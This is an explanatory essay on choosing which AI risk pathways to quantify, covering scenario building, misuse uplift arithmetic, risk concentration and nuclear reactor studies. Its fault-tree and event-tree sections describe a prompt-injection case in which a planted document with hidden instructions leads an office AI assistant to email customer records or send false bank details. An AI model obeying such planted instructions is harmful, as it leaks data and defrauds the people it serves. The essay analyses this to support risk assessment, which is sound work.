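# Using scenario building to choose which AI risk pathways to quantify first

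## What is an AI risk pathway, and why can only a few be quantified?

AI risk modelling is the study of how an AI system could contribute to harm, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Developers can use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Regulators have also begun to ask for risk modelling. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. Most of the methods come from older safety fields such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can list most of the ways a machine fails before they start calculating.

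AI analysts face a long, vague list of risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue, combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. Many of the entries overlap, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), and a single entry can cover many different chains of events. Analysts don't have time to quantify them all, so they have to pick a few. Their main aid in choosing is scenario building, which means laying out the pathways from hazard to harm step by step before assigning any numbers.

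### From hazard to harm

In the case of ransomware, one hazard, or source of possible harm, is an AI model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Suppose a criminal group gets access to the model and uses it to find a flaw in a web application that a small company runs on the open internet. The group breaks in, gains administrator rights, moves from the first machine to the ones that hold customer records, copies the records out and encrypts the originals. Then it demands money for the decryption key and for keeping the records private. The harm is what the company loses, which includes the ransom it pays, some days of business and the cost of repairs.

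The whole chain, from capable model to lost money, is a risk pathway. A scenario is a written instance of that pathway that specifies the type of attacker, the type of victim and the steps. If the victim were a large company with a security team instead of a small company, the pathway would be much the same, but the scenario would be new and most of its numbers would change. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a detailed model of nearly this attack, one of nine cyber scenarios from SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management.

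AI developers can easily mistake the hazard for the risk because they can test a model's capabilities in the laboratory but not what criminals will do with it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published estimates of AI risk mostly stop at measuring capabilities. The paper treats a capability score as an input to a risk model. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show how many groups would use the model, whom they would attack, or whether the victims' defences would hold.

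The distinction is much older than AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated it with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. In a rowboat the risk is great, and on a liner it is small. They then gave a definition of risk that AI risk modellers still use. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each answer fills one line of a table, and each line is a triplet (s, p, x), where s describes a scenario, p is its probability and x measures the damage. The risk is the full set of lines:

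R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, preferring "probability and consequence". Suppose one risk is a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and another is a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion. Both multiply out to $100,000, yet hardly anyone would prepare for them in the same way. Kaplan and Garrick instead sorted the scenarios by damage and plotted, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much, which shows the rare disasters that an average hides.

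They also addressed a criticism of the Reactor Safety Study, the American government's 1975 attempt to calculate the risk of nuclear accidents. Critics had said that any list of scenarios is finite and may leave out the dangerous one. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and added a line to the table, labelled "other", with its own probability, for every scenario the analysts had not thought of. For AI, this line must also include the pathways that analysts identified but had no time to quantify. Together, the two groups make up the unmodelled remainder, and every decision to quantify one pathway leaves others in it.

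### Building scenarios and estimating them

Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into two tasks that match the triplet. Scenario building supplies s by describing what happens, in what order, and what must be true for each step to follow. Risk estimation supplies p (likelihood) and x (severity), as numbers or as categories such as "unlikely" and "severe". In their account, a well-formed scenario names the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a defence may stop the chain, and the final harm. In the ransomware case, one precondition is an exploitable flaw the company has not fixed, and one defence is software that detects an intruder moving between machines.

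When there are many possible pathways to harm, Touzet and colleagues also want analysts to use the written scenarios to decide which to quantify first, so that limited resources go to the scenarios likely to contribute most to overall risk. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly ask developers to prioritize the most severe and probable harms from the full space of scenarios.

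Touzet and colleagues observe that what people currently quantify often depends more on which measurements happen to exist than on any causal account of where the risk lies. For example, if there is a good test for hacking skill but none for social engineering, people quantify the risk from hacking.

### The arithmetic of a misuse scenario

For a scenario in which people misuse an AI system, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the risk into four factors:

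expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They run the calculation twice. The first run gives the baseline risk, the risk when AI provides no meaningful help. The second gives the risk when the attackers have a capable model. The difference is the uplift. Here is the ransomware scenario worked through with invented numbers, chosen only to keep the sums easy:

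| Factor (all figures invented) | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Probability of success | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Harm per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.1 |
| Expected harm per year | $2.0 million | $6.6 million | 3.3 |

At baseline, 20 groups make 1,000 attempts, 20 of which succeed, and victims lose $2 million. With AI, there are 2,000 attempts and 60 successes, and victims lose $6.6 million, an uplift of $4.6 million a year. The total loss more than tripled even though no single factor rose by more than 60%, so anyone who looked at the factors one at a time could easily have missed this pathway.

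The probability of success usually takes the most work to estimate, because it is itself a product. The attackers must complete every step, so the analyst multiplies together the chances of each step succeeding, given that the earlier ones did. Suppose the group breaks in with probability 0.4, gains administrator rights with probability 0.5, reaches the valuable machines with probability 0.5, and copies and encrypts the data before anyone intervenes with probability 0.2. The product is 0.02, the baseline figure in the table. If AI helps only with the last step, raising its probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the product becomes 0.03.

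The result is an average, the kind of single number that Kaplan and Garrick distrusted. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for a range on each factor, draw thousands of random values from the ranges and report the spread of results. They concede that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and not the full variety of outcomes, so the method probably understates risks with very rare, very large losses. They want analysts to model those risks separately. The model also leaves out some links between factors. For example, if an attack became more likely to succeed, more groups would presumably attempt it.

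The baseline can also be hard to establish. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no AI-free version to compare with. In misuse scenarios, the baseline comes from past attacks, but Jackson and colleagues expect attacks without AI help to become harder to find in the records as attackers adopt AI. They suggest that eventually the only way to measure uplift may be to recruit participants and compare their performance with and without AI.

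Few published models trace a pathway all the way from AI capability to harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, does so for self-spreading software that destroys data. Its researchers surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about a scenario in which AI had made a rare class of powerful exploits widely available. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 was about three times as high in that scenario as without such AI. Their median estimate of total annual damage was two to five times as high, in the tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the researchers describe the uncertainty as high. Still, an increase that large is a good reason to quantify this pathway before most others.

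A written scenario is useful even without numbers because it makes explicit the assumptions behind it and the steps on which an attack depends. Numbers also let an analyst compare scenarios with each other or with a regulator's limit, and they make it easier for others to notice when the analyst is wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that the next year's losses can disprove a forecast that damages will rise tenfold, while a forecast that they will rise "significantly" is very hard to refute.

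Expressing a risk in numbers does not make the assessment accurate. Touzet and colleagues warn of quantitative bias, the habit of giving a figure more weight than its evidence supports. For this reason, the ransomware modelling team advises against using its model's exact estimates for decisions.

### What one full model costs

There is little direct evidence about how AI changes each factor, so the numbers come largely from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting estimates and their uncertainty from specialists. In the ransomware study, the researchers showed experts a set of hacking tasks of rising difficulty. For each task, they asked what value a given factor would have if that task were the hardest an AI model could reliably solve. The experts answered alone, discussed their answers in a workshop, and then answered again.

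A model of this kind often has tens of parameters, and the method requires estimates of each at about five levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues trimmed the ransomware model to ten factors for the experts to estimate, partly by leaving out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Each expert still had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of four numbers: a best guess, a low value, a high value, and a degree of confidence in the range. Each expert therefore had to provide 200 numbers per round, or 400 over the two rounds, along with written reasons.

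SaferAI estimates that having human experts quantify this one scenario would cost about $10,000 and take eight weeks. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists for the panel, and nine agreed. Cyber is a comparatively easy case because there are plenty of past attacks to learn from. Murray and colleagues suspect that people who know both AI and biology are even scarcer.

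One way to save money is to let AI do the estimating. The SaferAI team did this for its other eight scenarios, using simulated experts with different professional profiles. On the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to those from human experts. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were much lower, and the resulting estimates of total uplift could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Newer models have since surpassed it, so the gap may have narrowed.

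The other option is to skip the detailed model and ask experts how much damage they expect in a year. They can then account for things that a fixed chain of steps leaves out, such as defenders spending more once losses mount. SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about, and that only a detailed model can show which factor drives the total. But it has acknowledged that it had not compared the accuracy of the two approaches. If direct questions do nearly as well, analysts could use them to cover many pathways roughly with little effort, and reserve the full model for pathways where they need to know what drives the risk.

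### The selection problem

As a very crude estimate, quantifying just one scenario for each of the 1,725 entries in the MIT repository would cost about $17 million at SaferAI's price, which a large AI company could pay. Finding enough expert time would be harder. Each scenario needs nine experts working part-time for up to a month, so the whole set would take up to 1,300 person-years of part-time work. Much of it would be out of date before anyone finished, because AI models and criminal methods keep changing.

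The analyst has a long list of pathways, a budget that covers a handful, and an instruction to choose those that contribute most to the total risk. But the analyst has to choose before building the full model, which is meant to estimate those contributions. Analysts therefore screen scenarios first, using quick judgments or rough bounds to decide which ones get a full quantitative model. Even a large risk may not be worth modeling, though, if no plausible result would change what anyone does, a consideration that decision theorists call the value of information.

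A poor screen is hard to detect afterwards, because nobody calculates the risk of the pathways it rejected. Adding up the finished models does not reveal the problem either. Murray and colleagues say they gave up breadth for depth and have no figure for total risk. They started with cyber partly because AI was already raising the risk there and partly because the field suits quantification. Both are sensible reasons for testing a new method, but the second has no bearing on whether cyber attacks will cause most of the harm.

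How much it matters that the screen is rough depends on how unevenly the risk is spread across the pathways. If three pathways out of a thousand account for most of it, a crude ranking has a fair chance of including them. If hundreds have similar shares, nearly all of the risk will remain unmodelled even when the analyst chooses well and builds a handful of excellent models.

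## Do a few pathways really account for most of the risk?

There is a good mathematical reason to expect risk to be spread unevenly across pathways, and most studies of nuclear reactors found this pattern. But how uneven the risk looks also depends on how good the estimates are, which harm the analyst counts, and how the analyst separates one pathway from another.

### Why multiplication makes risk uneven

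Suppose one misuse pathway scores three times as high as another on each of the four factors multiplied to get expected harm, from the number of actors to the harm per success. No single difference is remarkable, but together they make the first pathway 81 times as risky.

When many independent factors multiply, the results tend towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Most pathways then carry a middling risk, and a few carry far more. The standard deviation of the natural logarithms, written s, measures how uneven the risks are. A pathway one standard deviation above the median has 2.7 times the median risk if s = 1, and 7.4 times if s = 2.

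To see what share of the risk the top pathways hold, imagine two bell curves on the same logarithmic scale. In one, every pathway counts equally. In the other, each pathway counts in proportion to its risk. For lognormal risks, the weighted curve has the same shape as the unweighted one but lies s standard deviations further to the right. Now take the riskiest fraction p of the pathways, meaning everything above a cut-off z standard deviations from the middle of the unweighted curve. That cut-off is only z − s standard deviations from the middle of the weighted curve, so a larger part of the weighted curve lies above it:

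share of risk held by the top fraction p = Φ(s − z)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x, and z satisfies Φ(z) = 1 − p. For the top 10% of pathways, z is 1.28. Their share is Φ(−0.28), or 39%, when s = 1, and Φ(0.72), or 76%, when s = 2.

| s | Risk at the 95th percentile ÷ risk at the 5th | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 22% | 3% |
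| 1 | 27 | 39% | 9% |
| 2 | 720 | 76% | 37% |
| 3 | 19,000 | 96% | 75% |

For three pathways out of a thousand to hold even half the risk, s would have to be about 2.75. At that spread, a pathway near the top of the list is thousands of times as risky as one near the bottom. The formula also assumes a very long list, so on a real list of a few hundred pathways with a large s, the share held by the top few would vary a good deal by chance.

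The value of s depends on how much each factor varies from one pathway to the next. If the factors are independent, s² is the sum of the squares of their log standard deviations. Four factors with log standard deviations of 0.5 give s = 1, and four with log standard deviations of 1 give s = 2. The factors are probably not independent, though. If the groups that can do the most damage are also the fewest, the factors partly offset each other and the risks are more even across pathways.

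These shares also assume that the analyst knows the true ranking. Rough estimates make risk look more concentrated than it is, because errors add to the spread. Suppose the true s is 2 and the errors are independent with the same spread, so estimates are commonly wrong by a factor of seven. The estimates then have a spread of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 and, taken at face value, would put 94% of the risk in the top 10% of pathways. The pathways chosen this way would really hold about 55%. Errors of this size are quite possible, since SaferAI's human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten on the same total.

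### What the reactor studies found

Nuclear engineers have quantified long lists of accidents for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published two major studies. One of them, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), covered one plant of each main American design: Surry in Virginia, a pressurised water reactor, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, a boiling water reactor. It estimated how often the reactor core would melt and which failures would cause a meltdown.

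For Surry, the analysts estimated about 60 core melts per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Small leaks, from holes between half an inch and two inches across, contributed about 20 of the 60. Large pipe breaks, which had received much more attention from regulators, contributed about 3. The analysts thought a small leak was ten times as likely as a large break, and the emergency pumps for small leaks were not much more reliable than those for large breaks.

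At Peach Bottom the total was about 30 per million reactor-years. Most of it came from two problems, failure to remove the heat that a reactor keeps producing after it shuts down and failure to shut the reactor down quickly when something went wrong. These figures are all medians, which do not add up exactly, so the shares are approximate.

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, also in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The pumps that supplied its steam generators with water stopped, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then opened and stuck, and coolant escaped much as it would through a small leak. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

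The Three Mile Island accident began with a routine disturbance and became a small leak, both of which the 1975 analysts had ranked well above a large pipe break. They had also found human error to be an important cause of failure in many safety systems. But in their main small-leak sequences the emergency cooling failed, whereas in the accident it worked until the operators throttled it.

The study's total held up less well than its ranking. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. At the study's average of 50 core melts per million reactor-years, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. The country may have been unlucky or the estimate may have been too low, and one accident isn't enough to tell which. But the ranking matters more than the total for choosing what to study.

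The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants, including the original two. The table gives the NRC's mean estimates for accidents that begin inside the plant, and the shares calculated from them. The unit is again events per million reactor-years, but this study counted core damage, not only melting.

| Type of accident | Surry | Share | Peach Bottom | Share |
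|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all AC power ("station blackout") | 27.4 | 68% | 2.2 | 49% |
| Failure to shut down after a disturbance | 1.6 | 4% | 1.9 | 42% |
| Coolant leak inside the containment building | 6.0 | 15% | 0.26 | 6% |
| Leak that bypasses the containment building | 3.4 | 8% | – | – |
| Other disturbances | 2.0 | 5% | 0.14 | 3% |
| Total | 40 | | 4.5 | |

One type of accident accounts for two-thirds of the total at Surry, and two types account for nine-tenths at Peach Bottom. In the lognormal formula, the spread between the groups gives an s of about 1.1 at Surry and 1.4 at Peach Bottom. Four or five values are far too few to test whether the distribution is lognormal, but both values of s are well below the 2.75 mentioned earlier.

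The leading accidents had changed since 1975. Surry's owners had connected several safety systems between its two reactors so that one could help the other. This greatly reduced the danger from leaks, even though the NRC now thought small leaks were ten times as likely to start because it had discovered that the seals on the main coolant pumps could fail. At Peach Bottom, new equipment and better simulations had reduced both of the old leading problems. The NRC noted that when engineers eliminate the leading type of accident, the next one takes its place. A type of accident can therefore make up a large share of a plant's risk even when the risk it poses is small. Station blackout made up half of Peach Bottom's total, but it was less than a tenth as likely there as at Surry.

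A ranking from one plant may not apply to another either. The NRC's median estimate for Zion, a plant near Chicago, was 240 per million reactor-years, against 1.9 for Peach Bottom. Some differences may come from the analysts rather than the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compared Callaway in Missouri with Wolf Creek in Kansas, two plants of the same standardised design. In the Callaway analysis, some events were 10 to 20 times as likely to lead to core damage as in the Wolf Creek analysis. If analyses of such similar plants can differ that much, a share of 68% could easily be much higher or lower.

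### Which risk, and compared with what?

The shares in the table leave out earthquakes and fires. In 1975 the NRC's analysts judged that earthquakes were unlikely to affect the overall result. For the 1990 study, the NRC calculated earthquake risk twice using the same model of the plant, once with estimates of ground shaking from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and once with estimates from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body.

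The Livermore estimates put the frequency of core damage from earthquakes at Surry at 120 per million reactor-years, three times the total for all internal accidents. The industry estimates gave 25, which is less than the internal total. For Peach Bottom, the Livermore estimates gave 77 and the industry estimates gave 3.1. Fires there came to 20, more than four times the total for internal accidents. The ranking of Peach Bottom's internal accidents therefore covers less than a fifth of the plant's overall risk, even with the lower earthquake figure. The total for those accidents is also below 10 per million reactor-years, and the NRC advised caution with any frequency that low because events that nobody had considered might matter more.

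The ranking also depends on which harm is measured. At Surry, leaks that bypass the containment building made up only 8% of core damage from internal accidents, but they caused most of the expected deaths because the building would usually hold in the radioactive material in the other accidents. The 1975 analysts had found the same pattern. Their bypass accident accounted for about 4 of Surry's 60 core melts per million reactor-years and was the main source of the largest releases. If analysts had screened accidents by core damage, they would have spent most of their time on station blackout and little on the accidents most likely to kill people.

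AI analysts face a worse version of this problem because their pathways do not share an outcome like core damage. Fraud would rank higher by number of successful attacks, while biological weapons might rank higher by expected deaths. An analyst therefore has to decide how to measure risk before asking whether a few pathways account for most of it.

### Rare disasters

Losses in other fields can be very concentrated. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed around 50 million people by a common estimate. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics killed about a million each, and the 2009 pandemic killed perhaps 300,000. The 1918 pandemic therefore caused roughly 95% of the deaths from the four, or nearly 90% using a low estimate of 17 million deaths. In cybersecurity, officials put the damage done in 2017 by the self-spreading NotPetya software at about $10 billion, which equals the damage from 100,000 ransomware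 attacks costing $100,000 each.

These examples show that losses are concentrated in a few events, but not whether they are concentrated in a few pathways, because all four pandemics followed broadly the same pathway. Losses from a single pathway can have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total, so past losses are a poor guide to ranking pathways.

Suppose one kind of attack costs $10 million every year. Another costs nothing in most years but has a 1-in-100 chance each year of costing $5 billion, so its expected cost is $50 million a year, five times as much. Estimating the rare attack's cost from a 20-year record would give a badly wrong figure. There is an 82% chance that the record contains no such disaster, and an analyst who ranked by past losses would then put the steady attack first. If the record does contain one, the average loss is at least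 $250 million a year, at least five times the true expected cost.

Simulation has a similar weakness. The NRC pointed out that when its estimates of a radioactive release ranged over many orders of magnitude, a few very high samples could pull the mean above the 95th percentile. With a lognormal distribution, this happens once the standard deviation of the natural log passes about 3.3. The mean then depends almost entirely on the upper tail, where there is the least evidence.

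Medians avoid this problem but can understate the risk. On the Livermore estimates, Surry's internal accidents ranked above earthquakes by median (23 to 15) but below them by mean (40 to 120). Someone who wants to reduce expected harm needs the mean, because the median doesn't reflect how bad the tail is. But if a pathway ranks first only because of its tail, its ranking is uncertain. It may still deserve a full model, because better evidence about it could change the ranking.

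### How grouping creates a dominant pathway

The NRC observed that four or five categories of accident, sometimes fewer, usually contribute almost all the core damage. This is weak support for prioritisation, because the NRC had sorted Surry's internal accidents into only five groups and Peach Bottom's into four, so four or five groups were almost certain to cover nearly everything. The finding that a single group accounted for 68% is much better evidence. The NRC described its choice of categories as convenient and "not unique in a mathematical sense".

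Whether a few pathways account for most of the risk depends partly on how finely the list divides them. Suppose ransomware accounts for half of the risk on a list, and the next largest entry accounts for 8%. If an analyst splits ransomware into ten scenarios, one for each type of victim, with 5% each, the 8% entry moves to the top, although the underlying risks haven't changed. Splitting the other entries while leaving ransomware whole would make ransomware look more dominant than before.

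In the 1975 figures for Surry, the largest single sequence, a small leak followed by a failure to inject emergency cooling water, contributed about 9 of the 60 core melts per million reactor-years, or 15%. All the sequences that began with a small leak made up about a third. Leaks and pipe breaks of every size, not counting those that bypassed the containment building, made up about half. Any of these could reasonably be called the leading pathway's share, depending on how broadly a pathway is defined.

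Some accidents also belong to more than one group. An earthquake can cut a plant's power supply and wreck its backup generators, and the resulting accident is both an earthquake accident and a station blackout. The NRC counted such accidents under earthquakes. In AI, if a criminal uses a model to write a convincing email and then to break into a network, the crime could fall under fraud, hacking or both.

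For planning, the most useful way to group pathways is by what one model can cover. The analyst should group ten types of victim together if the same model can handle them all with a few changed inputs, and list them separately if each type needs its own panel of experts. A group's combined share of the risk then shows how useful its model would be.

Another approach is to look for steps that many scenarios share. The NRC did this by setting the probability of one event to zero and recalculating the total. At Surry, removing the loss of outside power would have cut core damage from internal accidents by about 61%. Ensuring that one particular diesel generator always started would have cut it by about 25%. These percentages can add up to more than 100, because preventing either of two failures may stop the same accident. They have the advantage of not changing when someone regroups the scenarios.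 An AI risk analyst could similarly ask how much the total would fall if models could not help attackers find new software flaws, whatever the attackers went on to do with them.

### How concentrated is AI risk?

Much less is known about AI. Touzet and colleagues point out that published scenarios tend to cover one field at a time, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues add that there are few systematic ways to compare the importance of catastrophic scenarios. Without comparable estimates across fields, nobody can calculate each pathway's share of the total risk. SaferAI's nine cyber models don't fill this gap. The team chose scenarios that it expected to carry the most risk, so the spread among them is weak evidence about the pathways it left out.

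The multiplication argument still applies and is a fair reason to expect AI risks to be uneven. Estimates of rare catastrophes also vary so widely that one of them could dominate any total. But the reactor results may not carry over, partly because attackers adapt. Improving a reactor's backup generators doesn't make a pipe more likely to burst, but criminals who find one method blocked will often try another. A leading pathway in AI misuse could therefore lose its place much faster than one in a reactor.

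A rough measurement would not have to take much work. Researchers could draw 50 pathways at random from a catalogue, including unpromising ones, and ask several experts to guess the annual harm from each to the nearest power of ten. The spread of the answers would give a first estimate of s. Disagreement among the experts would show how much of that spread was error, but would not reveal mistakes they all shared.

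## How are the possible pathways laid out, and how is the first cut made?

Before ranking pathways, the analyst has to turn broad catalogue entries, such as "cyber attacks", into candidate pathways specific enough that two experts would picture roughly the same events. One way is to start from a harm and work back to its causes. Another is to start from the AI system and ask what it could lead to. Analysts can also list every combination of attributes, such as attackers and targets. All of these methods produce far more candidates than anyone can model, so each needs a first cut.

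### Working backwards from a harm

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a harm and works back to its causes. The analyst writes the harm at the top, lists what would have to happen for it to occur, and repeats this for each item until the events are simple enough to estimate. Gates connect the events. An AND gate requires all of them to happen, and an OR gate requires only one. The *Reactor Safety Study* used fault trees to estimate how often safety systems would fail. Touzet and colleagues include them among the engineering tools they adapt to AI.

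Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read customer records and send email. The harm is that the assistant emails the records to a criminal. There are five basic events:

- A: the criminal plants a document with hidden instructions among the files the assistant reads.
- B: the criminal takes over an employee's account.
- C: the assistant obeys the harmful instruction.
- D: the filter that scans outgoing mail misses the records.
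- E: an employee approves the message without checking it.

The tree connects them like this:

| Event | Gate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The records reach the criminal | AND | a harmful instruction, C, D and approval of the message |
| The assistant receives a harmful instruction | OR | A or B |
| Someone approves the message | OR | E or B |

B appears twice because a criminal who controls an employee's account can give the instruction and also approve the message.

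A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the harm. It is minimal if taking away any one event would leave too little. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes OR as addition and AND as multiplication, then multiplies out the brackets:

harm = (A + B) × C × D × (E + B) = ACDE + ABCD + BCDE + BCD

The last term has only one B because requiring the same event twice adds nothing. The two middle terms are redundant because each contains B, C and D, which are enough on their own. That leaves two minimal cut sets, {A, C, D, E} and {B, C, D}, each of which is a candidate pathway. In the first, the criminal plants a document and a careless employee approves the message. In the second, the criminal hijacks an account and can act without anyone's help.

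The algebra affects the result once the events have probabilities. Suppose the events are independent, with invented yearly probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.02 for B, 0.5 for C, 0.2 for D and 0.1 for E. The planted document then leads to a leak with probability 0.001, and the hijacked account with probability 0.002, even though hijacking an account is only a fifth as likely as planting a document. The total is about 0.0030. An analyst who multiplied the gates' probabilities together without noticing that B appears under two of them would get about 0.0014, less than half the right answer.

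But fault trees soon become unmanageable. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, divides attacks into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. If an attack needed all 14 and there were three ways to carry out each, the tree would have about 4.8 million (3¹⁴) minimal cut sets.

In their cyber paper, Murray and colleagues used one chain of tactics per scenario, and split a tactic into specific techniques only where that seemed worth the effort. They had considered building attack trees, the cybersecurity version of fault trees, for a typical network of each kind of victim. They decided against it because one network can't represent thousands of different victims, there is little data about specific networks, and experts might not be able to supply all the estimates.

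When they do split a tactic, they sometimes need a gate that ordinary fault trees lack. An attacker might smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would raise the risk of exposure. If the methods have success rates of 0.3 and 0.2, an OR gate gives a 0.44 chance of success, because it assumes that the attacker can try both. The researchers use what they call a CHOICE gate, which limits the attacker to one method, so the chance is at most 0.3.

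A fault tree contains only the causes the analyst thought of. Engineers sometimes add a "leak" probability to a gate to cover everything else. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. Their estimates therefore assume that the model includes every route attackers could take.

AI makes this assumption harder to defend. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can break a neural network into components with known failure rates, the way engineers can with a power grid. An AI system may also fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram. In the example above, the tree is most reliable for the mail filter and the approval step, and least reliable for C, the assistant's decision to obey.

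A fault tree has to start from a harm, which is a bigger limitation when choosing what to quantify. The tree for leaked records would not show that a planted document could also make the assistant send customers a false bank account number for their payments.

### Working forwards from the AI system

An event tree runs in the other direction, starting with an initiating event and branching wherever something could go more than one way. If a criminal plants the document, the assistant may ignore it or obey. If it obeys, the filter may block the message or miss it, and if the filter misses it, the employee may refuse or approve. This gives four endings, only one of which is a leak. The probability of the leak is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001, the same as for the matching cut set. But an analyst working forwards will also ask what else an obedient assistant might do, which makes them more likely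 to find the false bank account number.

To cover a whole AI system, the analyst needs a list of places to start. Wisakanto and her co-authors, who work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, provide one in a method they call aspect-oriented hazard analysis. They describe an AI system under four headings:

- capabilities, meaning what it can do, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology or computer security
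- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings it works with, such as internet access
- impact domains, the parts of the world where harm could occur, such as people's privacy or public infrastructure

Each heading divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. The taxonomy includes examples at the lowest levels, but assessors have to add hazards specific to the system they are assessing.

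For each aspect, assessors carry out a "bottleneck analysis". They suppose that aspect is as strong as it could plausibly be, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. For the office assistant, they might suppose it had the same skills but could access the payment system, or had the same access but was much better at long-term planning.

Assessors also look for harm from both competence and incompetence. An AI system can do something harmful well, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email, or fail at something people relied on it to do. Wisakanto and colleagues are particularly concerned about combinations of the two, such as a system that plans well but misunderstands its safety guidelines.

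More thorough versions of the method also cover interactions between aspects. A system with detailed knowledge of computer security might do little damage until it also has privileged access to a network. But a system with 40 aspects has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend looking for larger combinations among threats that people have already described or can imagine, instead of checking every one.

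The assessors then write out each pathway from the system to the harm. In one of the paper's examples, which is similar to the office assistant, an attacker slips a document with hidden instructions into the outside documents an AI system takes in. The system stores it, later retrieves it while answering a routine question, and then forwards sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it. The paper recommends checking such chains in both directions, because working backwards from real cases of harm can expose gaps in the forward analysis.

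The first cut is much less systematic than the taxonomy. When there are too many pathways under an aspect, assessors choose using "their initial qualitative understanding of potential harm severity", informed by similar cases and well-known threat models. This brings back some of the bias towards familiar threats that the taxonomy was meant to remove. Assessors make the cut separately within each aspect, which limits this bias because a few famous threats can't fill the whole list. They must also record why they think they have examined enough of one aspect before moving to the next.

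Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth because, they argue, a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Murray and colleagues find the approach systematic but say that the resulting choice of scenarios could be overwhelming. There is also little evidence yet about how consistent the approach is. The workbook that guides assessors was an early version in its first user tests when the paper came out, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave comparisons of different assessors' findings to future studies.

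Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, works on a smaller scale. He takes six widely discussed risks, describes each along seven dimensions, and maps how one example might unfold. The table below gives his descriptions of three of them. "Variable" means a risk can take more than one value.

| Dimension | Possible values | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Cyber attack | International conflict over AI |
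|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Competent | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both | Humans | Variable | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent, or several interacting | Single | Single | Variable |
| Linearity | A direct chain, or feedback and cascades | Linear | Linear | Non-linear |
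| Reach | Mainly those directly involved, or outsiders too | Internalised | Internalised | Externalised |
| Order | A direct effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | First | First | Second |

Some of these labels are debatable. Chin classes the release of a biological weapon as "internalised", although a contagious disease would spread far beyond anyone involved in the attack. Still, the table shows that weapons and cyber attacks have almost the same profile. An analyst who modelled only those two would learn nothing about risks that build up through feedback or through many agents interacting.

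Two risks with similar profiles can still be distinct. Chin notes that AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian state resembles weapons misuse on these dimensions but comes about very differently.

That is why he also draws pathway maps, which run from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents. Someone uses it to design, produce and release a pathogen, and a pandemic follows. The map marks where people could intervene, from limiting what the tool can do to controlling the outbreak.

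The map is much vaguer for international conflict. The hazard is a tense relationship between countries racing to build AI, and Chin writes that any event could trigger the harm. Analysts therefore can't count attempts per year, so the four-factor formula for misuse doesn't apply. Climate damage from data centres has a similar problem, because it accumulates without any single event. If analysts quantify only pathways with a countable starting event, they will leave out both, however serious they are.

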